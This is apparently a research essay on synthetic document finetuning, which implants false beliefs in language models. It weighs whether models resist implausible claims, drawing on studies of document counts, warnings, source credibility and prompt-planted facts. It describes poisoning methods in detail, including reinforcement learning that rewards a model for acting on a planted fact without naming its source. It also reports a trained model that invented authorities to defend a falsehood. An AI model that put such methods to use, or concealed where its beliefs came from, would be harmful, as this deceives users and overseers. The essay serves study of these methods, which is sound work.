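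The training also blurred the distinction between true and false in general. In the 8B model, the gap between the probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 before training. Training on a false claim reduced it to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations barely changed the gap, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a shift to an unfamiliar kind of text may be enough to cause the blurring, even without false claims. The blurring remained when new probes were trained on the fine-tuned models, so outdated probes are unlikely to explain it.

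The probe's outputs do not seem to be reliable probabilities. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but before training, the averages for the consequences and their negations added up to 0.88, 1.20 and 1.23 in the 3B model. The sums were closer to 1 overall in the 8B model, at 0.87, 0.97 and 0.98. The implanted claims also influenced related beliefs less in the 8B model. Their expected consequences became more likely only for the claim about mathematics, compared with all three claims in the 3B model.

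The post's results for the implanted claims themselves are more useful for assessing resistance, because their gains in log-odds can be compared. The last column of this table is calculated from the published probabilities.

| Claim | Documents | Model | Before | After | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | 40,000 | 8B | 0.09 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| Cake recipe | 40,000 | 3B | 0.27 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
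| Mathematics depends on location | 80,000 | 8B | 0.40 | 0.94 | 3.2 |
| Mathematics depends on location | 80,000 | 3B | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.3 |
| New dwarf planet | 60,000 | 8B | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| New dwarf planet | 60,000 | 3B | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.8 |

In the 8B model, the implausible cake claim finished at 0.47, which the probe classified as slightly more likely false than true, and the plausible dwarf planet claim finished at 0.94. Only the dwarf planet claim ended up classified as true, but the cake claim gained more than twice as much in log-odds, from fewer documents. If low priors made claims harder to implant, the cake claim should have gained less.

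Six figures from three claims are too few to rule out resistance. The claims had different numbers of documents, both models are small, and rounding makes gains near 1 imprecise. The comparison also depends on the probe's estimates of the priors, some of which are doubtful. Still, the figures fit training that stopped too early better than resistance to the claim. A simple test would have been to train the 8B model on 80,000 documents about cakes, the number used for mathematics, and see whether the claim could pass 0.5.

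## Whether stronger training closes the gap

If training on the cake claim stopped too early, more training should lead the model to accept it, and the same could hold for other claims that start far from acceptance. A low score after a fixed amount of training could mean that the model needs more training, or that it would not accept the claim even with more. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by continuing the training.

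### The training signal for an improbable word

One might expect a model to learn less from a sentence it finds absurd, but the mathematics of training gives no reason to think so. A language model first gives every possible next token a score, called a logit and written z, then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training reduces −log pₜ, where t is the token that comes next in the training text. The gradient shows how fast this loss changes as each logit changes:

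∂(−log pₜ)/∂zₜ = pₜ − 1

∂(−log pₜ)/∂zⱼ = pⱼ, for every other token j

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it pushes the target's logit up with a strength of 1 − pₜ, where pₜ is the target's probability, and pushes each rival's logit down in proportion to that rival's probability. A target with a probability of 0.5 gets an upward push of 0.5, while one with a probability of 0.000001 gets 0.999999. Implausible answers therefore get a stronger push, which weakens only as their probability rises.

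A small example shows how much extra training a low starting point requires. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each training step moves each logit by 0.05 times its gradient. A new answer that starts with log-odds of −2 becomes as probable as the old one after about 29 steps. Starting from −6 takes about 70 steps, and starting from −10 takes about 110. The answer at −10 starts out more than 2,000 times less probable than the answer at −2, but takes less than four times as many steps.

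Real training adjusts weights rather than adjusting logits directly, so the same training signal can shift one answer more than another. The signal is also strong only where the model predicts the text poorly. If a synthetic document opens by stating the cubic law, the model can predict later mentions of it from the opening, so those mentions contribute little. Most of the useful signal probably comes from the first statement of the claim in each document.

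### Surprising text spreads further

Experiments on single texts support the idea that surprise does not prevent learning. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, had a language model write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords that name a colour, place, job or food. The texts ranged from true facts to fantasies and scrambled words. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, including it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. After learning a text that described vermilion as the colour people most often associate with joy, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

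Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measure it by how many times more probable the keyword becomes after unrelated prompts on the same theme. Priming was stronger the less probable the keyword was in its text before training. It was clear when that probability was below about one in a thousand and slight when it was above. This pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. In PaLM-2, three presentations of a text were enough to produce it, even when the text appeared in only one of every 20 batches.

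Low baselines alone don't explain the pattern, because for any one keyword, the unrelated prompts and the keyword's starting probabilities after them are the same whichever of its 110 texts the model learns. A model that ignored surprising text would not behave like this. But priming doesn't show that the model believes the text. The claim about joy doesn't imply that sand is vermilion, so calling sand vermilion looks more like a misdirected update than acceptance of a fact.

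The researchers say they do not yet know the mechanism behind priming. One possible explanation is that memorising a surprising text requires a larger change to the model. Priming and memorisation grew together over the first five training steps in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. When the researchers cancelled the largest 8% of the weight changes in PaLM-2, priming fell by a median of 96% and memorisation was largely unaffected.

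They also rewrote the 48 texts that caused the most priming so that related words led up to the keyword. One rewritten text describes a ripe banana as "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion". This made the keyword less surprising and cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in the other two models, while the models still memorised the original text. Synthetic documents may work similarly, since their background and supporting reasons prepare the model for the claim. So how surprising a false claim is depends partly on the text around it, which researchers can change.

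### Delay and refusal in a toy model

A toy model can show how a delay in uptake would differ from a refusal. It takes the earlier hypothetical example, in which training added the same amount to every claim's log-odds, and varies the amount of training. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers:

belief = σ(prior log-odds + training effect)

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability. In the first three columns of results, the training effect is the same for every claim. In the last column, the training effect cannot exceed 6, which represents the model refusing the claim.

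| Training effect | Prior −2 | Prior −6 | Prior −10 | Prior −10 with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.02 |

With a training effect of 8, the model seems to accept the claims at −2 and −6 and reject the claim at −10. An effect of 12 raises belief in the claim at −10 to 0.88. With refusal, belief stays at 0.02 no matter how much training the researchers add.

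The two columns for a prior of −10 are identical until the effect reaches 6, so one low score cannot distinguish a delay from a refusal. A flat start cannot distinguish them either. Between effects of 0 and 4, the claim at −10 gains as much in log-odds as the others, but its probability rises only from 0.00005 to 0.002, and a test with a few dozen questions would not detect that increase.

A curve that levels off at a low value doesn't prove refusal either, because other things can limit the effect of further training. Material that the documents don't address, such as simulation code containing the inverse square law, may still support the true answer. More articles about the cubic law would then do little, but documents containing code might help.

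Connected beliefs can weaken a claim in a similar way. If the documents leave the model's knowledge of Neptune's orbit unchanged, a question that mentions the orbit also brings up evidence against the cubic law. Suppose this evidence subtracts 6 from the claim's log-odds. A claim that scores 0.88 on a plain question would then score 0.02, and one that scores 0.998 would score 0.5. So a claim should need more training to pass a test that brings up contrary evidence.

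The training method also limits how much the weights can change. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. For a square weight matrix with 8,192 rows, which has about 67 million entries, a rank-64 adapter has about a million trainable numbers and a rank-1 adapter has 16,384. Researchers can raise the rank, vary the documents or teach the consequences of the claim. If belief still levelled off at a low value, refusal would be a better explanation than weak training.

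### Documents, epochs and adapters

Slocum and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether belief levels off as training documents increase. They trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief in the false claims typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, subtle and before-cutoff claims already scored high on open questions and on questions with one true and one false option. Scores for egregious claims kept rising up to 40,000 documents, as did scores on the harder test in which the model sees the full true and false accounts and decides which is more likely.

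This looks like a delay, since the least plausible claims and the most demanding test both needed more documents. Egregious claims had not reached their ceiling at 10,000 documents, but we don't know where their curve would end. The largest number tried was 40,000, and a curve on its way to 60% can look much like one on its way to 95%. The link between a claim's prior log probability and its final score doesn't settle this, since we would expect it whether implausible claims are learned more slowly or never fully learned. Extending the curve would not be very expensive. Slocum and colleagues paid $80 to generate 40,000 documents, so at that rate 400,000 would cost about $800 per claim, plus the training.

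They also kept the number of training steps fixed and reduced the number of different documents. A substantial reduction didn't weaken belief in the more plausible claims, but it did weaken belief in egregious ones. Belief in the claim that programmers skip code under an "ignore" comment, measured with open questions, fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents about 20 times each instead of 40,000 documents once.

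The toy model can explain this more simply, without assuming that implausible claims have a special need for variety. If the scores behaved like probabilities, a fall from 80% to 50% would be a loss of 1.4 in log-odds. The same loss would take a plausible claim from 99.8% to 99.0%, a change too small to notice.

Repetition probably weakens training because the gradient shrinks as the model memorises a document. By the twentieth reading, 1 − p may be small for most of the document's tokens. A new document makes the same claim in words that the model cannot yet predict, so the gradient is larger. Counting steps therefore overstates how much training the model got from the small set of documents.

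Low-rank adapters are a clearer case of more training fixing a failure. After one pass through 40,000 documents, rank-1 adapters implanted beliefs much less well than the usual rank-64 adapters, but after ten passes they implanted strong beliefs too. Someone who stopped after one pass might have wrongly concluded that the model resisted the claims. This result is about the strength of updates in general, though, not egregious claims in particular. Whether extra effort helps also depends on the method, since AlphaEdit did not consistently improve when Slocum and colleagues gave it more rewrites of each claim.

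One of their experiments fits the toy model badly. They stated the false claim in the system prompt of models already trained with SDF. If the two influences added up, belief should have risen for every claim. It rose slightly for subtle and before-cutoff claims but fell significantly for egregious ones. Perhaps stating an absurd claim outright leads the model to evaluate it, or makes the claim look like an instruction. A larger distance to cover would not explain why adding pressure in favour of an implausible claim can reduce belief in it.

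### Larger models

In the tests of six implanted claims that Slocum and colleagues ran on models of different sizes, described earlier, belief rose with model size on two-option questions and on the comparison of full accounts. It stayed roughly level on open questions, where it was already close to the maximum. If better knowledge of the world made models resist falsehoods, belief should have fallen as models grew.

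The trend continued in the GPT-4.1 series, the most capable models the researchers tested, and belief was strongest in GPT-4.1 itself. OpenAI's service did not allow training on plain documents, so the researchers trained these models on invented chats in which the assistant repeated the false claims. In a separate experiment, chats worked as well as documents when the model learned to predict both sides of the conversation, but less well when it learned to predict only the assistant's side.

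These results count against the idea that resistance grows with size. But only two of the six claims were egregious, so an average over all six could hide a different trend for those two. The researchers had also developed their method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, where it worked best. On two of the tests, Gemma and Qwen models sometimes scored about 20% lower.

### One model for any fact in the prompt

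SDF normally requires a new training run for each set of false facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, with documents that treated each fact as true. Each training example was a fact in the tag followed by a document about it, and the model learned to predict only the document. To test the model, they filled the tag with a fact that was not in the training data and then used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

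An answer counted as showing belief if it acted on the fact and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning mentioned the tag or the prompt. The original Qwen3-8B model gave such answers to 9% of simple questions. The share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of facts.

The model had seen no documents about the test facts, so the training can't have worked by raising the probability of each one separately. It must have made the model more likely to accept whatever appeared in the tag. A false fact's prior therefore does not determine whether a model accepts it, and a model can learn to accept false facts in general.

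The number of documents grew with the number of facts. Every fact came with 100 documents, so 10,000 facts meant a million documents. However, the variety of facts seems to matter more than the number of documents. When the researchers trained on only 40 facts, going from one document per fact to 100 raised the rate from 0.21 to 0.28, and going to 500 raised it to 0.32. That last run used 20,000 documents, twice as many as the run with 100 facts, although the tests were not identical.

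The model also accepted false claims from two public datasets, most of them implausible statements about well-known people and places, such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan." Belief in these claims rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000, while belief in the researchers' own unseen facts rose from about 0.54 to 0.76. In log-odds, the public claims gained about 2.1 and the researchers' own facts about 1.0. The two sets differ in more than plausibility, but if the model resisted implausible claims, the public claims should have gained less than the researchers' facts, not more.

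When questions required working out consequences or making rough estimates, the model used egregious, subtle and before-cutoff facts nearly as often as SDF models trained on one fact each. In practical tasks, it cited the prompt far more often. It also gave up its claims more easily when challenged, especially those about egregious and after-cutoff facts.

After-cutoff facts score low even though nothing in the model's training data contradicts them. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that a model with no knowledge of an event attributes the information to the prompt, which their measure counts as a failure. A low score can therefore arise without any conflicting knowledge, so the low scores of egregious facts are weaker evidence that models resist them. But some of the after-cutoff facts are themselves implausible, which could also explain some of their failures. In one, CERN announces in March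 2026 that it has discovered a new fundamental force that acts only on particles moving faster than 90% of the speed of light.

The researchers then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. With this training, belief matched that from ordinary SDF on some tests, though they note that the model might only have learned not to mention the tag. When they included a mild penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, the penalty blocked belief altogether. This shows how easily a limit on the update can be mistaken for the model refusing the fact.

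Behaviour alone could not settle whether the model believed the facts, so the researchers also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens, the method mentioned earlier that translates activations into words. The lens estimates how an activation in a middle layer affects the model's final output. At each position, they counted how many of the lens's top ten words related to falsity, such as "false", "mistaken" and their Chinese equivalents. The table gives the average count just after the model had read the fact in the tag.

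| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | False | 0.534 |
| Original model | True | 0.007 |
| SDF model | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model | False facts used to train other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Model trained with the tag | False, never seen in training | 0.013 |
| Model trained with the tag | True | 0.010 |

The model trained with the tag showed barely more sign of falsity for false facts than for true ones. The result held when the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model, so changes in how the models represent information probably don't explain it.

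A low count does not establish belief, however, because a model that had stopped checking its prompt for errors would also produce one. There is some sign of this, since training also lowered the count for other false statements that the researchers put in the system prompt without the tag, from 1.74 for the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained ones. Before reinforcement learning, the count for a fact also did not predict whether the model would defend that fact through two rebuttals (rank correlation 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to defend facts with higher counts (−0.37).

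Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model than Qwen3-8B, gave a less encouraging result. With 1,000 or more training facts, it acted on the fact in the tag about 90% of the time, but it acted on the fact without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It mostly followed the tag without treating the fact as its own knowledge. The researchers expect that more capable models might be harder to convince because they have stronger priors and are better able to notice a conflict. The two models differ in more than size, so this one comparison cannot confirm that.

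### Practical experience with newer models

Other work from 2026 uses newer models but does not compare claims by plausibility. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* tried a related approach on Gemini 3 Flash and reports that fine-tuning on chats instilled the traits robustly, even in unfamiliar situations. Because it tested traits rather than factual claims, it does not show whether such a model would accept the cubic law.

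In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe using SDF at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mainly on OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They usually trained on about 9,600 documents, totalling 20.5 million tokens. When they held the number of tokens fixed and compared one, three, five and seven passes through the documents, three often worked best.

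Moderate repetition may help even though heavy repetition hurts, which would explain why this result seems to conflict with the Llama experiments, where repetition hurt the uptake of egregious claims. Here the model made three passes over almost 7 million tokens of text, or 20.5 million in total. In the Llama experiment, the model read 2,000 documents, containing about a million tokens, 20 times.

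In the Apollo experiments, the main difficulty was that models could answer direct questions about the implanted information but often ignored it in tasks. Højmark and Scheurer got models to use it more by writing documents closer to the tasks, for example about the software a model would have to edit, and by leaving out the masked tag and sometimes the ordinary web pages. Putting the test prompts at the start of the training documents helped most, but it made some models much worse as chatbots. A model that ignores a false fact in a task may therefore have failed to recall it rather than rejected it.

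Stronger training also has drawbacks. Between 2% and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's responses trailed off into random tokens or text like its training documents, although Kimi K2.5's almost never did. The researchers also ran two standard tests of general ability on some of their trained models and found that performance had declined. If an egregious claim needs several times as much training, a model might adopt it only after becoming worse at other things.

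They also tried to strengthen a fact without further training. They took the difference between the trained model's logits and the original model's, multiplied it by a number α, and added the result to the trained model's logits. This method had some effect, but not enough to justify running two models at once.

In the toy model, this multiplies the training effect by 1 + α. With α = 0.5, a claim with a prior of −10 and a training effect of 8 would rise from 0.12 to 0.88. If training had not moved the claim, no value of α would raise it. Trying this on the cubic law and on a golfer's career decision would be an easy way to test whether training moves the implausible claim less, or moves it just as far from a lower starting point.

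## Warnings, sources and facts given in the prompt

If models learn a claim only when it seems credible, they should learn less from documents that look unreliable. A human reader would presumably trust a physics textbook more than a page with "this is false" at the top, even if both stated the same law of gravity. Researchers can test whether training works this way by keeping the claim fixed and changing the signs of reliability around it.

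### Documents with warnings

Slocum and colleagues added a warning to the top of every synthetic document and then trained models in the usual way. One version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the invented story and listed its false parts. A third, designed to be hard to miss, called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

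All of these warnings lowered belief in egregious claims but had little effect on belief in more plausible ones. The same happened when the researchers trained on invented chats, whether they put the warning at the start of the user's message or the assistant's reply.

When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warnings and recognised that the content was false. On most subjects, the original Llama 3.3 70B rated even the synthetic documents without warnings as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as those with warnings. It still took up many of the claims when the researchers trained it on the documents without warnings.

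SDF training also led models to rate documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model had. For some plausible claims, such as a false account of Kansas's 2022 vote on abortion, the trained models rated the documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A model's judgement of a document may therefore depend partly on what it already believes, which would make that judgement a poor safeguard once training is under way.

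Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either don't consider a document's reliability during training or detect that it is unreliable but learn its content anyway. This is unsurprising, because the training loss measures only how well the model predicts the text. A document about the cubic law states that law even if it opens with a warning, so learning to expect the law improves the model's predictions. The warning is absent at test time, so it can protect the model only if training has linked the claim to it.

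### Telling the model to pretend

Only one condition prevented uptake in every category. In that condition, Slocum and colleagues trained models on chats that opened with a system prompt containing the false story. The prompt labelled the story as false and instructed the model to pretend it was true during the conversation. When tested without this prompt, the models did not assert the false claims.

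The same instruction had a weaker effect at the top of documents:

| Added text | Effect in documents | Effect in chats |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the content is false | Lowers belief in egregious claims only | Lowers belief in egregious claims only |
| Label as false, with an instruction to pretend | Prevents belief in egregious claims and lowers scores when the model compares the full true and false accounts | Prevents belief in all categories |

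The chat format can't be the whole explanation, since training on chats with a simple warning still implanted the more plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues think the instruction leads the model to adopt a role, and training then changes how the model plays that role but not its ordinary answers.

A simpler explanation may be that a chat model given the false story and an instruction to act on it can already predict much of what the replies will say, so it has much less to learn from them. For example, if the instruction raises the probability of the false answer from 0.001 to 0.9, the size of the gradient on that answer's logit, which is one minus its probability, falls from 0.999 to 0.1. The instruction would have less effect in a document if models follow instructions more reliably in a system prompt. Researchers could check this explanation by measuring the loss on the chat replies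 before training, with and without the instruction. If the loss is already low with the instruction, the lack of uptake is weak evidence that the model judged the claims and rejected them.

### Famous, invented and missing sources

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their finished documents to change how credible the sources looked. In one version they replaced every invented person and institution with a real, well-known one. In another they used believable invented names, and in a third they removed affiliations and other marks of credibility. None of these changes affected the model's belief in the implanted facts.

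Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, especially the comparison of full accounts, which are themselves written in technical language. But the rewriting changed much more than the names and often made the documents more generic, so the researchers could not tell what caused the drop.

The researchers also tried plain explanatory text that stated the claim without presenting it as a news article, textbook or other document. It worked less well than the usual documents, even with the same number of tokens. Since the institutions named in the documents made no difference, I think the documents more likely worked better because they presented the claim in more varied settings than because they looked published.

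Agreement between documents matters more than their apparent source. As described earlier, making documents consistent with the invented story considerably strengthened models' belief in it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which internally consistent misinformation could be harder for models to filter out than diverse errors. The paper states that this is not evidence of a vulnerability in commercial models.

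A likely reason is that varied errors partly cancel out. If a hundred documents give a hundred different laws of gravity, each pushes the model towards a different answer, while a hundred documents that all give the cubic law push it the same way. Agreement between independent sources is also a reasonable sign of truth. Synthetic documents are not independent, since they all come from one description, but the training loss does not adjust for this.

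### Scrutiny or a ceiling

One possible explanation for the effect of warnings on egregious claims is that an absurd claim prompts the model to examine the document, and the warning then gives it a reason to discount the content. A plausible claim would not prompt this examination, so the warning would go unused.

The same result could come from a ceiling effect, in which belief in plausible claims is so high that a moderate loss doesn't show. The log-odds model from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose that a warning cuts the training effect from 8 to 6 for every claim:

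| Claim | Prior log-odds | Belief without warning | Belief with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | −2 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Egregious | −6 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The warning lowers the log-odds of both claims by 2. On a 40-question test, however, the plausible claim would lose less than one answer on average, while the egregious claim would lose about 15. A researcher who looked only at the scores would conclude that the warning affected the egregious claim alone.

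Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by repeating the experiment with fewer documents, so that belief in plausible claims is also well below the ceiling. If the training effect were 4 and a warning cut it by the same proportion, to 3, belief in the plausible claim would fall from 0.88 to 0.73. A drop that large should be detectable, and its absence would be evidence against the ceiling reading.

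This experiment should use the same number of documents for both kinds of claim and compare losses in log-odds. Training each claim until belief reached the same level would be a mistake, because the egregious claim needs a training effect of 8 to reach 0.88, while the plausible one needs only 4. A warning that removed a quarter of the effect would then lower belief in the egregious claim by 2 in log-odds and in the plausible claim by 1. This difference would look like greater scrutiny of the egregious claim, even though the warning had discounted every document equally.

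The choice of test also affects how much uptake is measured, because direct questions easily produce near-maximum scores. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents chose the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game where the models' answers about capital cities determined which card they played, the false training raised choices of the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

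Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that a warning could affect a model's decisions without changing its direct answers, though they did not study warnings. They also found that models can take up one part of a false story and lose another. Models trained on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires repeated the claim that people had been arrested for arson, even when they no longer repeated the posts' inflated number of arrests. A single belief score for the whole story would not show this difference.

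### Learning which sources to trust

Models can learn to treat sources differently. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and random strings in place of real sources.

The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. In the first stage of training, the model saw questions and answers about each alias, along with separate definitions stating whom it stood for. Every definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag always conflicted with them. For example, if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra with the reliable tag, then "xyz" was a queen in the answers.

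In the second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The model's loss was essentially the same on both kinds of definition, so it had learned to predict them equally well but made more use of the content of those with the reliable tag.

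Krasheninnikov and colleagues then varied how well the tags predicted reliability. The model ignored tags that were right only half the time. When tags were right 95% of the time, it relied more on them than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. The effect was generally stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at one billion parameters.

These results don't contradict those of Slocum and colleagues. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first gave the model a reason to use the tag by training it on many examples in which the tag predicted whether a definition would help with other text. Slocum and colleagues added their warnings and famous names without any such training, and what the models already knew about famous institutions was apparently not enough to change how they learned from the documents. Slocum and colleagues also used tens of thousands of documents per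 claim, which could have overwhelmed a small effect.

In an experiment closer to a plain-language warning, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags, so some definitions explicitly denied the link between alias and person. The model learned the "is" definitions better when the test asked for the person's name, but not when it asked about attributes, such as the country where the person lived. Even a direct denial therefore had a limited effect on what the model learned from the text.

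It may be too strong to say the model trusted the reliable tag. When the researchers asked it directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. They also used only toy datasets. All the definitions were equally arbitrary, so the experiment shows that uptake can depend on the source, but not whether it depends on plausibility.

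In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger put both true and false facts inside their special tag so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Researchers who wanted warnings to work could instead teach a model to treat them as such a sign, by first training it on many documents that carry a warning and make claims that conflict with the rest of its training data. They could then use SDF documents with the same warning to try to implant new claims. If the warning now protected the model from plausible claims too, it would have failed earlier because the model had too little training in using it.

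### False claims in the prompt

Claims in a prompt are a different case, because the claim, its source and any warning are all in the model's context when it answers. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied what models of that period did when a document in the prompt contradicted their own answer. They asked 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names. They paired each question with a document containing the answer, then changed that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied most numbers by between 0.1 and 10. Changes to names ranged from slight (Bob Green to Rob Greene) to absurd (Blob Lawnface).

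When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Models followed the document less often the further it was from their own answer. For example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine without a document. It accepted a document that said 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the document said 300 mg.

Across the six subjects, the models also followed the document less often when they gave their original answer a higher probability, with a drop of about 1 to 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in that probability. This is evidence that the strength of the existing answer matters, as well as the improbability of the new one.

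The straight lines that Wu and colleagues fitted to these results describe a gradual decline in acceptance. A model that only added the document's influence to its prior log-odds would also accept distant values less often, without any separate check on credibility. But the averages can't rule out such a check, because they would still decline gradually if the model had a sharp limit on what it would accept and that limit differed from question to question.

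The instructions also made a difference. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 either to rely strictly on the document or to use reasonable judgement. With the looser instruction, the model followed the document less often, and its confidence in its own answer mattered more. The results therefore measure how closely the model follows instructions as well as what it believes.

Models can be much less likely to accept a false claim when it comes from a user. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* (2026), researchers at the University of Arizona repeated 100 false statements to seven models up to 50 times in a conversation. GPT-4o agreed in fewer than 1% of interactions and GPT-3.5 in 12.3%. Agreement was more common when the subject was obscure. GPT-4o, which was also tested in ClashEval, was far less likely to accept a user's repeated claim than a document it had been told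 to use. The models are old by now, and the questions differed, since the Arizona set included obvious nonsense and many ClashEval questions were obscure. Still, the contrast suggests that a claim's role in the prompt may matter a good deal, while the named source of a training document seems to matter very little.

How a prompt presents a claim can also matter. Slocum and colleagues found that the best of 20 persuasive system prompts worked better than either pasting in the full description of the false world or adding 20 example exchanges, eight of which answered questions as if the claim were true. As reported earlier, though, models readily abandoned claims given in the prompt when debating them.

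A model can also follow a document while doubting it. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, the original Qwen3-8B often gave answers consistent with a false fact in the prompt, but almost always named the prompt as the source. ClashEval compares the model's answer with the document and with the model's earlier answer, so it cannot distinguish a model that believes the document from one that only reports its contents.

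After Sutradhar and Roger trained the model to accept facts in the tag, it sometimes defended them by appealing to their credibility. In one case it invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. Even so, ordinary SDF models maintained the false fact more often than this model did, in every category, when a question assumed the true fact and maintaining the false one meant contradicting the user.

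### A prompt on top of training

The strongest evidence for scrutiny comes from the previous section, where adding a prompt to SDF lowered belief in egregious claims but slightly raised belief in subtle and before-cutoff ones. The ceiling effect can't explain this, because a prompt that added any support should have raised belief in the egregious claims, which had the most room to rise.

However, the model might answer partly from the prompt and partly from its training, so that its score falls between what each method achieves alone. Wang and colleagues found prompts much weaker than SDF only for the more egregious claims. Suppose, then, that an egregious claim scores 0.8 with SDF and 0.4 with a prompt, while a plausible claim scores 0.90 with SDF and 0.95 with a prompt. The averages would be 0.6 for the egregious claim and 0.925 for the plausible one, so adding the prompt to SDF would lower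 belief in the first and slightly raise it in the second, much as Slocum and colleagues observed. This would not explain why prompts do so badly with egregious claims.

An average can't be lower than both of the numbers that go into it, so if belief in an egregious claim fell below its level with the prompt alone, averaging could not be the explanation, and scrutiny would become more likely as the explanation. Researchers could also replace the persuasive prompt with one that mentions the subject without taking a side. If that lowered belief too, drawing attention to the claim would be enough to lower belief in it.

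## Comparison with credibility-limited belief revision

A model that accepted plausible claims but examined absurd ones would resemble the agent that logicians describe in the theory of credibility-limited belief revision. The theory is precise enough to test against the experiments one condition at a time.

### The success postulate and its replacement

The classical theory of belief revision goes back to a 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose initials give it the name AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything its members logically imply. When the agent learns a sentence φ, it replaces K with a new set, K∗φ, which must satisfy six basic postulates (¬φ means "not φ"):

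| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closure | K∗φ includes everything that it implies |
| Success | K∗φ includes φ |
| Inclusion | K∗φ includes nothing beyond what K and φ together imply |
| Vacuity | If K does not include ¬φ, the agent adds φ, draws the consequences and gives up nothing |
| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is K∗φ |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent inputs lead to the same result |

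Because of the success postulate, an AGM agent that hears of an inverse cube law of gravity believes it at once and gives up whatever conflicts with it. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, dropped this postulate and kept as much of the rest as they could. Their operator, written ∘, has two cases:

K∘φ = K∗φ, if φ belongs to C

K∘φ = K, otherwise

C is the set of credible sentences.

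The definition does not specify which sentences are credible. One option, which Hansson and colleagues adapt from Makinson, is to start with a set of core beliefs that the agent will not give up and count a sentence as credible unless those beliefs imply its negation.

Suppose the core includes basic mechanics and the observed lengths of the planets' years, but nothing about recipes. No core belief rules out baking cakes at 450°F, so the agent accepts the claim and drops the figure of 350°F. The cubic law, together with mechanics, conflicts with the observed length of Neptune's year, so the core implies that the law is false and the agent's beliefs don't change.

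The cake model roughly fits this description, but the gravity model does not.

### Full acceptance or no change

Relative success requires that revising a belief set K by a sentence φ either leaves K unchanged (K∘φ = K) or produces a set that includes φ. The gravity model seems to satisfy neither alternative, since it used the cubic law to solve problems but rejected it when looking for errors.

A defender of the theory could give the model a separate belief set for each kind of task. Training would have revised the set that the model uses for solving problems and left alone the set that it uses for finding errors, so each set would satisfy relative success. But the cubic law would then be credible for one task and incredible for another, and a theory that allows a new credible set for every task could fit almost any result.

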